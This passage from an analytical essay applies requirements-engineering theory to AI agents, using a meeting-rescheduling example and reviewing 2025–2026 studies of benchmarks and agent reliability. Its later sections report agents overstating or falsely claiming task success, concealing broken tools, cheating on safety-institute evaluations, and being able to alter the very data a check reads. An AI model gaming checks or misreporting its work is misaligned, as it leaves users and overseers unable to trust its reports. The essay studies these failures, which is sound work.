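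Her claim about the effort is better supported. Yang and colleagues report that experts needed several person-weeks to write and review specifications for the 164 short exercises in HumanEval. A specification can take longer to get right than a program, even when it is much shorter.

Brooker's position resembles Jackson's reply to Swartout and Balzer, that a team may change requirements and specification in any order as long as they fit together at the end. But Brooker's documents combine requirements with "key design choices", and he does not mention a separate record of assumptions about the world. Suppose users complain that a delivery app sends couriers to the wrong door. The team can have an agent change the document and the code within the hour. But if nobody wrote down that the app assumes map coordinates mark a building's entrance, the team may revise the wrong sentence in the document.

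### What list problems leave out

For "remove duplicates", the machine has access to both the input list and the output list, and the user wants only the right output. Every phenomenon is shared, so the satisfaction argument doesn't need W and reduces to S ⇒ R. It can still fail because the model misread the request, as with the two meanings of "remove duplicates", or because the specification is too weak, as with the common elements, but not because of a false assumption about the world.

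The 28%, the 98.8% and the TiCoder results all come from benchmarks made up of such problems. High scores on them are good evidence that models can turn a clear request about data into logic, but they provide no evidence about whether a model would notice that the nurse might be out of earshot.

The same function acquires a W once somebody uses it for a purpose. Suppose a charity wants every household on its mailing list to get exactly one letter, and asks for a program that keeps one copy of each address and removes the duplicates. An agent writes the program and proves it correct for every possible list. One family is listed under both "12 High St" and "12 High Street", so it gets two letters. Two families in separate flats gave the same street address, so one of them gets nothing. Both errors come from the false assumption that two addresses are identical if and only if they belong to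 the same household, which no test on lists of numbers would have revealed.

The assumptions in proofs about compiled code are mostly about the computer. In the reference model of Gunter and colleagues, the processor and operating system belong to M, the platform. Anthropic's proofs hold within a model of a processor and of Linux, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The platform can be at fault, as an experiment with the compression library showed. The experiment, described on kirancodes.me, ran the library more than 105 million times on generated inputs. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the software that runs the verified code. It also found a flaw in an unverified part of the library.

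AI has therefore mainly reduced the work of meeting the seller's obligation in the reference model, which is to show that the program and platform satisfy S. The buyer still has to show that S is adequate and that W is true. For example, Anthropic's proof can't establish whether anyone will ever send the program a file larger than the 64-megabyte limit, because that depends on the program's users.

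### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of powerful AI systems should supply three things: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the safety specification according to the world model. In the terms used here, the world model is W, and the safety specification is a requirement, despite its name, because it is about effects in the world.

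A safety case in this form would have to state where nurses are, since the proof wouldn't go through otherwise. Regulators would also have something definite to inspect. But the proof's value depends on the accuracy of the world model, and the objection that formal descriptions of an informal world are approximations fully applies. Even a hospital's model can be wrong about a corridor, and a system that acts across an economy depends on far more assumptions. People and other systems will also change their behaviour in response to it.

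Developers can partly answer this by making the world model deliberately loose. For example, the model might allow a delay of up to fifteen minutes before a nurse hears the buzzer, instead of assuming that the nurse hears it at once. A proof from the looser model applies to many more nights on the ward. Engineers could not use this model to prove that help arrives within two minutes, but the hospital would then learn that it needs to change its staffing. However, a model loose enough to be safe may allow so much that engineers can prove nothing of interest.

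Writing such models by hand for every situation is impractical, so researchers have tested whether language models can do it. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) had five language models turn descriptions of situations into world models, written as formal games with players, states, possible actions and the probabilities of their outcomes. They compared the results for nine games with known rules against references they had written. Of 135 world models, 134 ran and were internally consistent, but only 28 matched the reference exactly.

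The models probably err less often than that gap suggests. The researchers had switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and a world model can score lower just for dividing a situation into finer states than the reference does. Claude Opus 5 exactly matched the reference once in 27 attempts and the much older Llama 3.3 did so nine times, which suggests that the score partly favors simpler world models. The result resembles the CLEVER audit, where defensible answers were also rejected because they did not match a single reference.

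Even a match would show only that the model had translated the description faithfully. That is enough for a game, where the rules define the world and a faithful translation of them is a true W. But a description of a hospital ward can be wrong, and a perfect translation would repeat its errors.

Djaffal and colleagues also included situations where people might reasonably disagree about what belongs in the model. In one, a robot arranges seats for a corporate dinner in Riyadh. The host company has asked for mixed seating, but a staff member privately tells the robot that the venue prefers to separate men and women. Two language models produced differently structured world models from this description. Engineers can check a model of a processor against the manufacturer's documentation and the chip, but to check a model of this dinner they would have to ask the host, the venue and the guests,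 whose answers might conflict.

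## 2026: a user's instruction to an AI agent, analysed as a requirement

An instruction to an AI agent is usually much shorter than the description of the dinner in Riyadh, but it can depend just as much on what other people know and want. Suppose that on Monday 7 December a user types, "Move Thursday's meeting with Dana to next week and make sure she knows." The agent can edit the user's calendar, see when colleagues are busy, and send email from the user's account. It finds that the user and Dana are both free at 10 o'clock on Tuesday the 15th, moves the calendar entry to that time, emails Dana, and reports that it has finished.

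Dana is working at a client's office until Wednesday evening and isn't reading her email. On Thursday morning she drives for an hour to the original meeting and finds nobody there. Every action the agent took was reasonable, but the result is what the user wanted to prevent.

Requirements researchers have long used this kind of task as an example. Van Lamsweerde's *The Meeting Scheduler System* is a deliberately sketchy description that a workshop on software specification offered as a shared exercise. The program it describes must get replies even from people who are slow to answer, keep everybody informed of changes, and keep the number of messages as small as possible. These aims conflict, and a team of analysts would have weeks to find a compromise, while the agent acts within a minute on an instruction of thirteen words.

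### What the agent can observe and control

| Phenomenon | Who controls it | Can the agent observe it? |
|---|---|---|
| What the user means by "next week" | User | Only through the user's words |
| Dana's commitments next week | Dana | Only those in her calendar |
| The date on the calendar entry | Agent or user | Yes |
| The sending of the email | Agent | Yes |
| The email's arrival in Dana's inbox | Mail system | Usually only if delivery fails |
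| Dana's reading of the email | Dana | No |
| Dana's belief about the date | Dana | No |
| Dana's reply | Dana | Yes |

The calendar entry seems to break the rule that either the world or the machine controls each phenomenon. Jackson and Zave apply the rule strictly to events but accept that both sides may sometimes change a shared state. An analyst would therefore record edits by the agent and edits by the user as separate kinds of event, either of which can change the date.

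The agent can move the entry by itself, but the meeting moves only if two people turn up at the new time.

The agent can use an email address only if it has information about whose it is, just as a lift controller needs the right floor recorded for each sensor. If the company employs two people called Dana, the agent can see both addresses but may not be able to tell which Dana the user means.

### Why "she knows" is not a specification

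Van Lamsweerde and Letier define knowledge as true belief. If *P* is the statement "the meeting is on Tuesday the 15th at 10", then

Knows(Dana, *P*) ⇔ Believes(Dana, *P*) ∧ *P*.

Philosophers would want more than this, but the definition is useful here because it separates the truth of *P*, which the agent can do a lot to bring about, from the belief, which only Dana can form. If the agent emails her and the calendar edit then fails, she has a false belief. If the user later moves the meeting to Wednesday, she stops knowing when it is, even though her belief hasn't changed.

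"She knows" breaks all three of Jackson and Zave's rules for a specification. It mentions Dana's belief, which the agent can't observe, and constrains that belief, which she controls. It also concerns the future. The agent reports success on Monday, but Dana has to know on Thursday, before she sets out, and still know on the following Tuesday.

This limit comes from the agent's interface with the world, so a more capable language model would not remove it. A different interface could help. If the agent telephoned Dana and she answered "Tuesday the 15th at ten, fine", the agent would have much better evidence of her belief than a sent email provides, though it still could not observe the belief directly.

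### A success condition and its assumptions

A developer who wants to test the agent automatically might write this success condition:

1. The calendar entry for Thursday's meeting with Dana now has a date in the following week.
2. After changing the entry, the agent sent the new date and time to Dana's email address.

Both parts mention only shared phenomena and past events, so a program can check them at once. Both are true while Dana is standing in the empty room. To get from them to what the user asked for, somebody has to assume at least the following:

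| Domain assumption | How it could be false |
|---|---|
| The agent moved the meeting that the user had in mind | The user has two meetings with Dana on Thursday |
| Both people can attend at the new time | Dana keeps her medical appointments out of the office calendar |
| The address belongs to the right Dana | The agent picked her namesake in another department |
| Dana reads the message before she sets out on Thursday | She is at a client's office and isn't checking email |
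| She understands the new date and remembers it | She misreads the message or forgets it |
| Nobody changes the date again without telling her | The user moves the entry by hand on Friday |

These assumptions make up W, and the success condition works as a proxy for the request only while they hold. Several are what van Lamsweerde calls expectations, because they depend on what people do. A company could make the fourth assumption more reliable by requiring staff to check email every day. The agent can't impose such a rule, and Dana may not know that anyone is relying on her to check her email daily.

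### Two obstacles

Van Lamsweerde and Letier have a pattern for finding obstacles that suits this request. The engineer picks a milestone that must come before the goal. Dana can't know the new time until word of it reaches her, so that is the milestone. If she still doesn't know by Thursday morning, there are only two possibilities:

- Word of the new time has not reached her.
- Word has reached her, but she still doesn't know the right time.

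Dana's stay at the client's office is an example of the first obstacle. For the second, suppose she does read her email on Monday evening, but the agent has written that the meeting is "next Tuesday". She takes this to mean the next day and turns up a week early. The agent could have prevented this with no extra effort by writing "Tuesday 15 December".

Van Lamsweerde and Letier proved that the two branches of this pattern cover every way of missing the goal, as long as the milestone is necessary. But the pattern covers only how Dana learns the new date. She might learn it on Monday and forget it by the following Tuesday. Preventing that would require a separate goal and perhaps a reminder.

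### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | New success condition | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for a reply | Dana has answered the email | She doesn't answer in time, or an automatic reply counts as an answer |
| Ask the user | The user has said how to reach Dana this week | The user is mistaken about her plans |
| Monitor | No sign of a problem has appeared | She hasn't read the email, and nothing reveals this |
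| Accept a weaker goal | Dana has confirmed, or the agent has warned the user that she hasn't | The user sees the warning too late |

Waiting for a reply gives the best evidence, but as a success condition it fails Letier and van Lamsweerde's realizability test, because the agent can't make Dana answer. If she didn't, the agent would fail however well it had done its own part. It would also have to stay active or start again later, because it couldn't finish the task on Monday.

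The agent could have saved Dana the drive by asking the user, "Is email a good way to reach Dana before Thursday?" The user might have known about the client and suggested a text message. Asking "Shall I tell Dana?" would have interrupted the user just as much and achieved nothing, since the instruction already answers that question.

Monitoring takes no effort from Dana or the user until it finds something. An out-of-office message would mean that the fourth assumption is probably false, and a delivery failure would mean that the email never arrived. But if the agent receives nothing, it can't tell whether Dana isn't checking her inbox or has read the email and sees no need to reply.

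Van Lamsweerde and Letier weaken a goal in their meeting example from "participants attend" to "participants attend or send their excuses". The equivalent here is that by noon on Wednesday, either Dana has confirmed the new time or the agent has told the user that she hasn't. This looks like the best choice because it usually takes one email and at most one interruption, and it leaves the user enough time to phone her. The agent should tell the user that it has changed the goal, since the user asked for more by saying "make sure". For a casual chat with a colleague at the next desk, doing nothing, which van Lamsweerde and Letier also list as an option, would be sensible.

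### How the agent differs from classical software

In slides for a talk, Jackson (2015) described the world around the zoo turnstile as "closed and reliably formalisable". That world includes visitors and a manager as well as equipment, but the analyst can list them all before anyone writes the program. The machine will deal only with coins, pushes, signals and a stop button.

An agent chooses part of its interface while it is running. It can tell Dana about the meeting by email, chat message or calendar notification, and each choice needs a different W. Email relies on Dana checking her inbox, while a calendar notification relies on her having notifications switched on. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's path can vary from run to run, so a developer who tests the email route may later find the agent using chat. The developer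 has to analyse every route the agent might take or restrict the agent to fewer routes.

Each request is also a new requirement, and no analyst examines it. The zoo's developers could spend weeks on two requirements because the turnstile would apply them to every visitor, but nobody will spend an afternoon analysing a request to move one meeting. An agent's developers can prepare for meetings in general, but they can't find out in advance where Dana will be this week. Research hasn't concentrated on this problem either. Ge and colleagues reviewed 355 papers on engineering agents and found that requirements accounted for the smallest share of the contributions and testing for the largest.

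Without an analyst, the language model fills the gaps with assumptions from its training. It may act as if office workers read their email within a day, which is true of most of them but not of Dana this week. Nobody wrote this assumption down, so the user can't correct it. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) proposes that agents keep an explicit record of how the environment works, what the tools do and what the task requires, which developers could inspect when something goes wrong. Such a record would help here if it contained the line "Dana reads email daily". It should also keep facts separate from requirements, as Jackson and Zave advised. However, the written assumptions may not be the ones that shaped the model's choice.

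### Evidence the agent can alter

Jackson and Zave required domain assumptions to hold regardless of what the machine does. This condition was easy to meet in their zoo turnstile example, because the computer had no way to put a coin in the slot.

Suppose the developer tries to improve the success condition by requiring Dana's status on the calendar entry to be "accepted". This relies on the domain assumption that the status is "accepted" only if Dana has seen the new time and agreed to it. If the agent has permission to edit everyone's entries, it can set the status itself, and the assumption is then true only if the agent refrains from doing so.

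An agent might do this without intending to deceive, perhaps simply because it is filling in a form and the field is empty. Jackson and Zave would split the event in two, an acceptance by Dana and one entered by the agent. But if the calendar stores the same word for both, a check that reads only the status can't distinguish them. The developer can remove the agent's permission to change other people's responses or have the check read a log of who made each change. Asking the agent not to change the field is weaker protection, because the assumption would still depend on the agent's behaviour.

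### Agentic Problem Frames

Park has proposed a method for agents that starts from Jackson's problem frames. Since requests are vague and vary, Park argues, developers can't finish the specification before the agent runs. The model has to form one each time. At time *t*, it combines an event *Eₜ*, such as a request, with a context *Cₜ* to produce an execution specification *Sₜ*:

(*Eₜ*, *Cₜ*) → *Sₜ*.

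The context contains the organisation's rules and documents, records of earlier successes, and descriptions of the available tools. In Park's main example, a user writes, "Prepare for my business trip to Busan next week." The agent looks up the company's price limits and the user's favourite hotel and turns the request into specific bookings.

The agent then works in what Park calls the act-verify-refine loop:

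1. Act: the agent forms *Sₜ* and carries it out, which changes the world.
2. Verify: the agent collects evidence of what happened and keeps the confirmed facts.
3. Refine: the agent adds those facts to its knowledge, and they become part of the context for the next round.

Verification consists of a callback and a confirmation. The callback establishes a fact, for example that an electronic ticket has arrived in the mailbox. The confirmation establishes that the result is what somebody wanted, for example when the user approves the itinerary. Park doesn't let the component that did the work give the confirmation.

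Developers set the boundaries in an agentic job description, which has five parts. Filled in for Dana's meeting, it might look like this:

| Part | Purpose | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | The result wanted in the world | The user and Dana meet next week, and neither turns up this Thursday |
| Workplace | The systems and people involved | Calendar, mail system, user, Dana |
| Scope | What the agent may and may not do | It may edit the user's entries but not other people's responses |
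| Operational context | Information for forming *Sₜ* | Which Dana the user works with, and how to reach her |
| Evaluation method | Evidence that the task is complete | The entry has the new date, and Dana has confirmed it |

This form is useful because it makes a developer state the result separately from the steps, and its scope and evaluation rows are natural places to protect the evidence. It is less clear where assumptions belong. Park maps the "K" of the satisfaction argument (W here) to the evaluation method, but an assumption such as "Dana reads her email daily" is not a method. Developers would do well to add a sixth row for assumptions.

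Park's travel example also makes confirmation look easier than it often is. The person who approves the itinerary is the person who will travel, so the approval confirms most of what matters. In the meeting example, the user can approve Tuesday at 10 but doesn't know whether Dana has heard about it. Confirmation has to come from the person the requirement is about, who may never have dealt with the agent. The travel agent's mission is to minimise the user's involvement, but its evaluation method requires the user's explicit approval. The job description doesn't specify how much involvement is worth the extra certainty.

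Park's evidence for the method is two conceptual case studies, one of the travel assistant and one of an agent that stops factory equipment when its vibration or temperature becomes dangerous. Park works out the tables, diagrams and scenarios for both but reports no trials of either agent, and invites partners to test the method in practice.

Park also offers a formula for how repeated rounds lead to success:

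lim (*t* → *T*) {*Sₜ*, *Kₜ*₊₁} ⊢ *R*.

The formula is meant to express that, as confirmed knowledge accumulates, it and the specification together come to imply the requirement. Park writes that the formula proves this, but gives no proof. The formula uses a limit, which needs a quantity that approaches a value. A set of statements either implies the requirement or doesn't, and Park defines no measure of how close a set is to implying it. A proof would also have to show that each round supplies missing facts.

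The loop can make matters worse. Suppose Dana has changed to a new email address, but the old mailbox still accepts messages. The agent writes to the old address, the mail server reports no error, and the agent records that the address works. Each time this happens, the agent gains another record that seems to support the mistake, and Dana still hasn't received a message. The loop helps only if its checks can detect the false assumption.

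Park further argues that when an agent fails, people should ask whether its managers supplied enough context, correct knowledge and clear criteria for success, instead of blaming the model. These are the right questions about Dana's wasted drive, but they don't cover an agent that had everything it needed and still moved the wrong entry. There the machine failed to meet its specification, and better context might not have helped.

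### Whether older methods need adapting

*4D-ARE* (Yu and Zhao, 2026) describes a similar concern, which arose from a financial-services project. An agent answered bank managers' questions without any technical fault. But when a manager asked why one region had reached only 80% of its deposit target, the agent repeated the 80%, added that staff made 4.2 customer visits a week, and recommended improving the figures. The manager had wanted to know the cause. In Yu and Zhao's method, designers first list the causes the agent should consider, from the team's own actions to its resources and the wider market, and then turn this list into the agent's prompt.

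They claim that designers must adapt goal-oriented methods such as KAOS before using them for prompted agents, for three reasons. The older methods assume that agents behave consistently, but language models are probabilistic. These methods also treat obstacles as exceptions, while a prompted agent needs prohibitions among its primary constraints. Finally, the methods produce specifications for code, and a prompted agent needs a specification for a prompt.

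The first two reasons are overstated. Van Lamsweerde and Letier developed obstacle analysis because people, devices and software sometimes behave unexpectedly. KAOS also has a standard goal type, "Avoid", which can express "never change another person's response" as directly as any prompt.

The third reason is much stronger. In the reference model of Gunter and colleagues, the seller proves that the program satisfies S. A prompt influences a language model, but nobody can currently prove that the language model will follow it. A team therefore has to rely on repeated tests, and on limits outside the language model such as permissions, for confidence that the agent satisfies S. The methods for relating S and W to R need much less change, because Dana's inbox is the same whether the sender is a conventional program or a language model.

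Yu and Zhao describe their evidence as preliminary and their findings as hypotheses. Their standard for a good answer also allows a complete but false chain of causes. An agent could wrongly tell the manager that new competitors led to too few visits, which led to the 80%, so someone still has to find out what is happening in the region.

### Four predictions

The analysis suggests four predictions about agents whose instructions concern the world. They are inferences from the requirements account, not published findings.

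An agent's success condition will tend to be weaker than the user's request, stronger than it, or stronger in some respects and weaker in others. "The agent sent an email" is weaker than "Dana knows", because it can be true when Dana hasn't read the email. "Dana replied" is stronger in one respect, because it fails if she reads the email and arrives on the right day without replying, but weaker in another, because an automatic reply satisfies it. Researchers could test this prediction by asking people like Dana what they knew and comparing their answers with the check results. If the two nearly always agreed, the prediction would be wrong. The prediction doesn't apply to tasks such as sorting a list, where a check can cover everything the user wants.

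As agents get better at carrying out instructions, unstated assumptions should cause a larger share of the remaining failures, just as careful testing of flight software removes coding errors and leaves mostly requirements errors. Better models may also guess more accurately or ask more often, so false assumptions could become less common too. But they will probably decline more slowly than execution mistakes, because a model can't infer Dana's travel plans from general knowledge about offices.

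A passed check should be weak evidence if the agent can influence the data being checked. Suppose 1,000 people are in Dana's position and 800 of them know about the change. Of those 800, 720 accept the new time, and 10 of the other 200 have calendars that accept automatically. That makes 730 acceptances, 99% of them from people who know. If the agent fills in half of the missing acceptances itself, there are 865, and 760 of them (88%) belong to people who know. If it fills in all of them, the figure falls to 80%, which is what the user would have expected without a check. The pass rate rises from 73% to 100%, so a developer who watched only that number would conclude that the agent had improved.

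Asking the user about facts in the world should help an agent more than asking what the words of an instruction mean. A model's training data contains many uses of "next week", so the model can usually guess what the phrase means, but the data probably contains nothing about where Dana is on Wednesday. However, a phrase such as "next Tuesday" is ambiguous even to people, and in a task like "remove duplicates" the only thing to ask about is what the words mean. Users also leave out preferences that are neither facts about the world nor definitions, such as a dislike of early meetings. If the user doesn't know the relevant fact, the agent should ask Dana.

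## 2025 and 2026: experiments on agents that pass the check and miss the requirement

Software projects let researchers compare an agent's success condition with what people wanted. On a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, an agent's change to a program counts as correct if it passes automatic tests. On a real project, a maintainer reads the proposed change, called a pull request, and decides whether to merge it. If success conditions are often weaker than the requests behind them, we should expect maintainers to reject many changes that pass the tests.

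METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examined whether maintainers would merge AI-written pull requests that pass SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 past issues from open-source projects. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three of those projects review 296 pull requests by five AI models. It did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each one.

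The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so some of their rejections reflect strict or inconsistent reviewing. METR therefore divided the models' merge rates by 68%. Even after this adjustment, the merge rate averaged 24 percentage points below the test score, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the models' changes that passed the tests.

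Some of the rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's standards. Others broke unrelated code, or did not solve the problem in the issue even though they had passed the tests. The unsolved problems are the clearest evidence for the prediction, because a reviewer's taste cannot explain them. But the agents had only one attempt, whereas human contributors can usually revise a change after a review. METR also thinks better prompting could probably fix many of the problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

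The prediction also allows for conditions stronger than the request. The maintainers checked 27 issues for valid changes that the tests had rejected and found such a change for only one issue, though OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that tests written for one change can reject other correct solutions.

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has built a benchmark around the maintainer's decision. According to *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), more than 20 open-source developers prepared tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each, and wrote criteria for grading the solutions. A solution that fails a "blocking" criterion scores zero. Some criteria concern thoroughness. For example, a prompt may describe a bug in one part of a program that a parallel part also has, and a thorough agent fixes both. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score in October 2026, at 45.5%.

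These scores are lower than some that come from tests alone, but much of the gap may be due to task difficulty. In Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 89.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 53.3% on FrontierCode 1.1, but the tasks are different, and the same model scored only 57.9% on the newer Terminal-Bench 4. METR's study is better evidence because it applied both standards to the same changes. Cognition also sells coding agents, and Epoch AI, a research group that reviews benchmarks, labels FrontierCode 1.1 "Not enough info" on its page of the same name.

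Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The test covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, scoring 65% on average. Their successors also fell short of the standard for an employee, although they lead Epoch's index of benchmark results, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. A good benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that an employer would accept the work. However, these results don't show whether the benchmarks check too little or the models lack skills that the benchmarks never covered.

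### What agents report

Users who have no tests often rely on the agent's report that it has finished. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) compares such reports with what the agents did. It classifies 235 of the claims it collected (69.3%) as overstating the task's success. In one case, the agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had pushed its work to a new branch in the project's repository instead of the requested pull request's branch.

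Another case involved a list of security findings. The agent raised a service's default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh and search again to see every serious finding. The argument behind that advice was:

- R: after a new search, the user sees all the serious findings.
- S: the service returns up to 20,000 results unless a request sets another limit.
- False part of W: the search page does not set a limit of its own.

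The page still requested 100 results at a time, so the new default had no effect. This assumption was about software, and the agent could probably have checked it by reading the search page's code. Many false assumptions in programming are also about software and can be checked in the code, which is one reason to expect coding agents to improve faster than agents that deal with people.

The collection contains only unfaithful claims, so the 69.3% is the share of those claims that overstate success, not the share of all reports. The same caution applies to a larger study by Tang and colleagues, summarised in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026). In 20,574 sessions with coding agents, inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes of misalignment, but most sessions may have contained no misalignment.

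A check that looks only at the final state, not at the agent's report, can still miss part of the request. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes an agent that had to deliver audio clips by an authorised route and report accurately on the delivery. In two runs, the agent tried to deliver the clips before it had permission, and the software rejected the attempt. It apologised for the error in one run, but told the user in the other that it had delivered the clips. In both runs, the agent later obtained permission and completed the delivery. Both received full reward because the check correctly confirmed the delivery but ignored the report, so the agent had no incentive to tell the truth.

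*CodeActionBench* (2026) reports results more favourable to agents. It had agents control robots by writing code, and compared their claims with the result of a hidden checking program. Three configurations correctly claimed success in 54 of 55, 36 of 37 and 30 of 34 successful attempts. But an agent that always claimed success would score perfectly on this measure, so failed attempts are a harder test of honesty. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* describes such a test by Guo and colleagues, who made tasks impossible by breaking tools or removing files. The agents concealed the problem and reported success.

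Premature claims can also be rare. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) required agents to report their progress with markers in 12 scenarios and eight deployments. Premature claims of completion ended only 1.6% of the runs, while missing markers ended 22.7%. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) found a similar omission in simulated household robots. InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 episodes but did not report this in 201 of them, and mostly kept moving around instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to report in only four episodes. A success condition that requires both the result and a report would fail InternVL in about half of the episodes where it reached the goal, so the condition would require more than the request did.

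### Failures that remain as agents improve

The second prediction is that unstated assumptions will cause a growing share of failures as agents make fewer mistakes in carrying out instructions. The five models METR studied, released between mid-2024 and late 2025, allow a rough test. The merge rate hardly changed between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but on many issues where its predecessor had failed the tests, the newer model passed them and fell short only on code quality. Across all five models, the merge rate rose more slowly than the test score, by 9.6 percentage points a year.

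METR's figures support the prediction only weakly. When METR kept only the models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, so there may be no difference. The next improvement, from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, was mostly in code quality, which suggests that models can also learn standards that a task doesn't state. The figures also bear on the prediction only indirectly, because a project's conventions are unstated requirements rather than assumptions about the world.

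FrontierCode provides stronger evidence that models can work out what a request leaves unsaid. A solution scores zero if it fails any blocking criterion, and at most 100% otherwise. If the published score is a simple average over attempts, Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 45.5%, met every blocking criterion in at least 45.5% of its attempts. The prompts state some of these criteria, but Cognition designed the benchmark to test whether agents can infer the rest from the request and the existing code.

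Execution mistakes haven't become rare either. A complete specification removes the need to guess what the user wants, but the agent still has to write the program. Cognition writes that models are now very good at following long and careful specifications, and quotes a task from Terminal-Bench 4.0 as an example. The task describes exactly which parts of a software library to rebuild and requires the new version to be at least 5,000 times faster. Cognition's model, SWE-2, scored 27.3% on the benchmark.

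### Rules that the instruction leaves out

A more direct test is to give an agent an instruction that omits some of the rules in force. Jeong, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *World State Generator*, built many small artificial worlds for this purpose. Each has objects, actions with rules, and a goal written both as a sentence for the agent to read and as a check for a program to run. In one, the sentence is "Put the invoice Acme Consulting through for payment", which doesn't mention that a draft invoice can't be submitted. An agent that tries to submit it is rejected, and should then add a step to have the invoice approved.

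Three open models made 226,316 runs in seven kinds of world. At least one state that the agent had planned failed to come about in 75.3% of the runs, and 61.5% of the runs reached the goal. The results for Gemma4-31B, one of the three models, vary widely:

| Kind of world | Example of a rule | Runs with at least one failed state | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | The software refuses to submit a draft invoice | 67.7% | 94.6% |
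| Constraint | A selection must not break a hidden policy | 97.6% | 62.5% |
| Physical | An action changes nothing unless its preconditions hold | 87.9% | 19.0% |

The 75.3% can include failures caused by ordinary mistakes, such as calculation errors, so it doesn't measure the effect of unstated rules alone. In the tool-use worlds, only 5.4% of runs missed the goal. Even if all of these runs had reached a failed state, agents must have recovered in at least 92% of the runs that reached one. Agents can evidently cope with an incomplete instruction when the software reports what was wrong.

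Agents can also get better at repair with training. Jeong and colleagues trained two open models on successful repairs and tested them on seven public benchmarks not used in the training. Success rates were 3.4 to 31.9 percentage points higher than with prompting alone. This counts against the expectation that failures from missing facts will decline slowly, at least for facts that an agent can discover from a rejected action.

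The artificial worlds made false assumptions easier to discover, though. The researchers included a world only if its goal was reachable, and a program enforced its rules. In the example of the meeting with Dana, by contrast, the calendar accepts the new date and the mail system accepts the message, so the agent gets no sign that anything is wrong. Experiments in artificial worlds can show how an agent responds to evidence that an assumption is false, but not how often it would get such evidence in real life.

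### What agents know about their surroundings

An agent might also succeed without knowing much about the world it works in. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, tested this with text games set in rooms with locked doors, containers and keys. In their method, Task-to-Quiz, an agent carries out tasks and then answers questions about the environment, such as where an object is or which key fits a lock. The benchmark has 30 environments, 224 tasks and 1,967 questions. Questions about properties such as whether a box is locked were especially hard, because an agent usually learns these properties only by trying to open things.

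| Model | Tasks completed | All questions answered correctly | Questions about properties answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68.8% | 50.2% | 35.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 63.8% | 54.3% | 27.6% |
| GLM-4.6 | 61.2% | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.4% | 58.6% | 43.7% |

GPT-5.1 completed the most tasks and had the lowest overall quiz score, while Qwen3-32B completed the fewest and had the highest. The scoring may explain part of this. If an agent never had the chance to learn a fact, the correct answer is that it can't answer, and a model that explored less faced more such questions.

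Completing a task is therefore poor evidence that an agent understands its surroundings correctly. But the results do not show that gaps in that understanding caused the failures, and Qwen3-32B's low completion rate suggests that missing knowledge was not its main problem. An agent needs to know only the facts its route depends on. Someone fetching an apple from the kitchen doesn't need to know whether the cellar is locked, but will need to know if the next errand is to the cellar.

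In another experiment, agents failed even though they could look up all the rules. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) described 50 planning tasks in ordinary language, including the requirements of every action, and checked each step against a hidden formal model. Four language models took part in 1,800 episodes. The best configuration solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it had to write a complete plan in advance, but no configuration solved more than 40% when it had to act step by step.

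Acting step by step should have been no harder, because an agent could look up the description, make the same plan and carry it out. But agents changed things far more often than they inspected them, and most failed episodes ended when an agent attempted an action whose requirements were not met. The agents failed because they did not use available information, so writing down more assumptions would not have prevented these failures. However, the experiment ended an episode after one such action, whereas the invoice software in *World State Generator* would have let the agent try again. The experiment also included older models, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite.

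### Checks within the agent's reach

The third prediction concerns agents that can influence the data being checked. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all the institute's capability evaluations. In the cybersecurity tests, a model must find a hidden string, called a flag, by solving a security problem within stated rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models tested, from OpenAI and Anthropic, took prohibited actions or other shortcuts, with a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

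The flag is meant to show that the model has the skill to solve the problem. This assumes that a model can get the flag only by the intended route. The flag is the same string however the model obtained it, so to check this assumption, evaluators have to examine what the model did.

A cheating rate can understate the share of passes that are false. Suppose an agent passes a check in half of its honest runs and in every run where it cheats. If it cheats in 140 of 1,000 runs (14%), it passes 570 times, and 140 of those passes (about 25%) are false.

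However, access to the evidence makes a check unreliable only to the extent that the agent uses that access. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that more capable models may become better at finding ways to cheat. A developer who measures a low rate of cheating in one set of tests and relies on it elsewhere has added to W the assumption that the rate will stay low. Removing the agent's access is safer because it doesn't depend on that assumption.

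### Asking a person or looking for oneself

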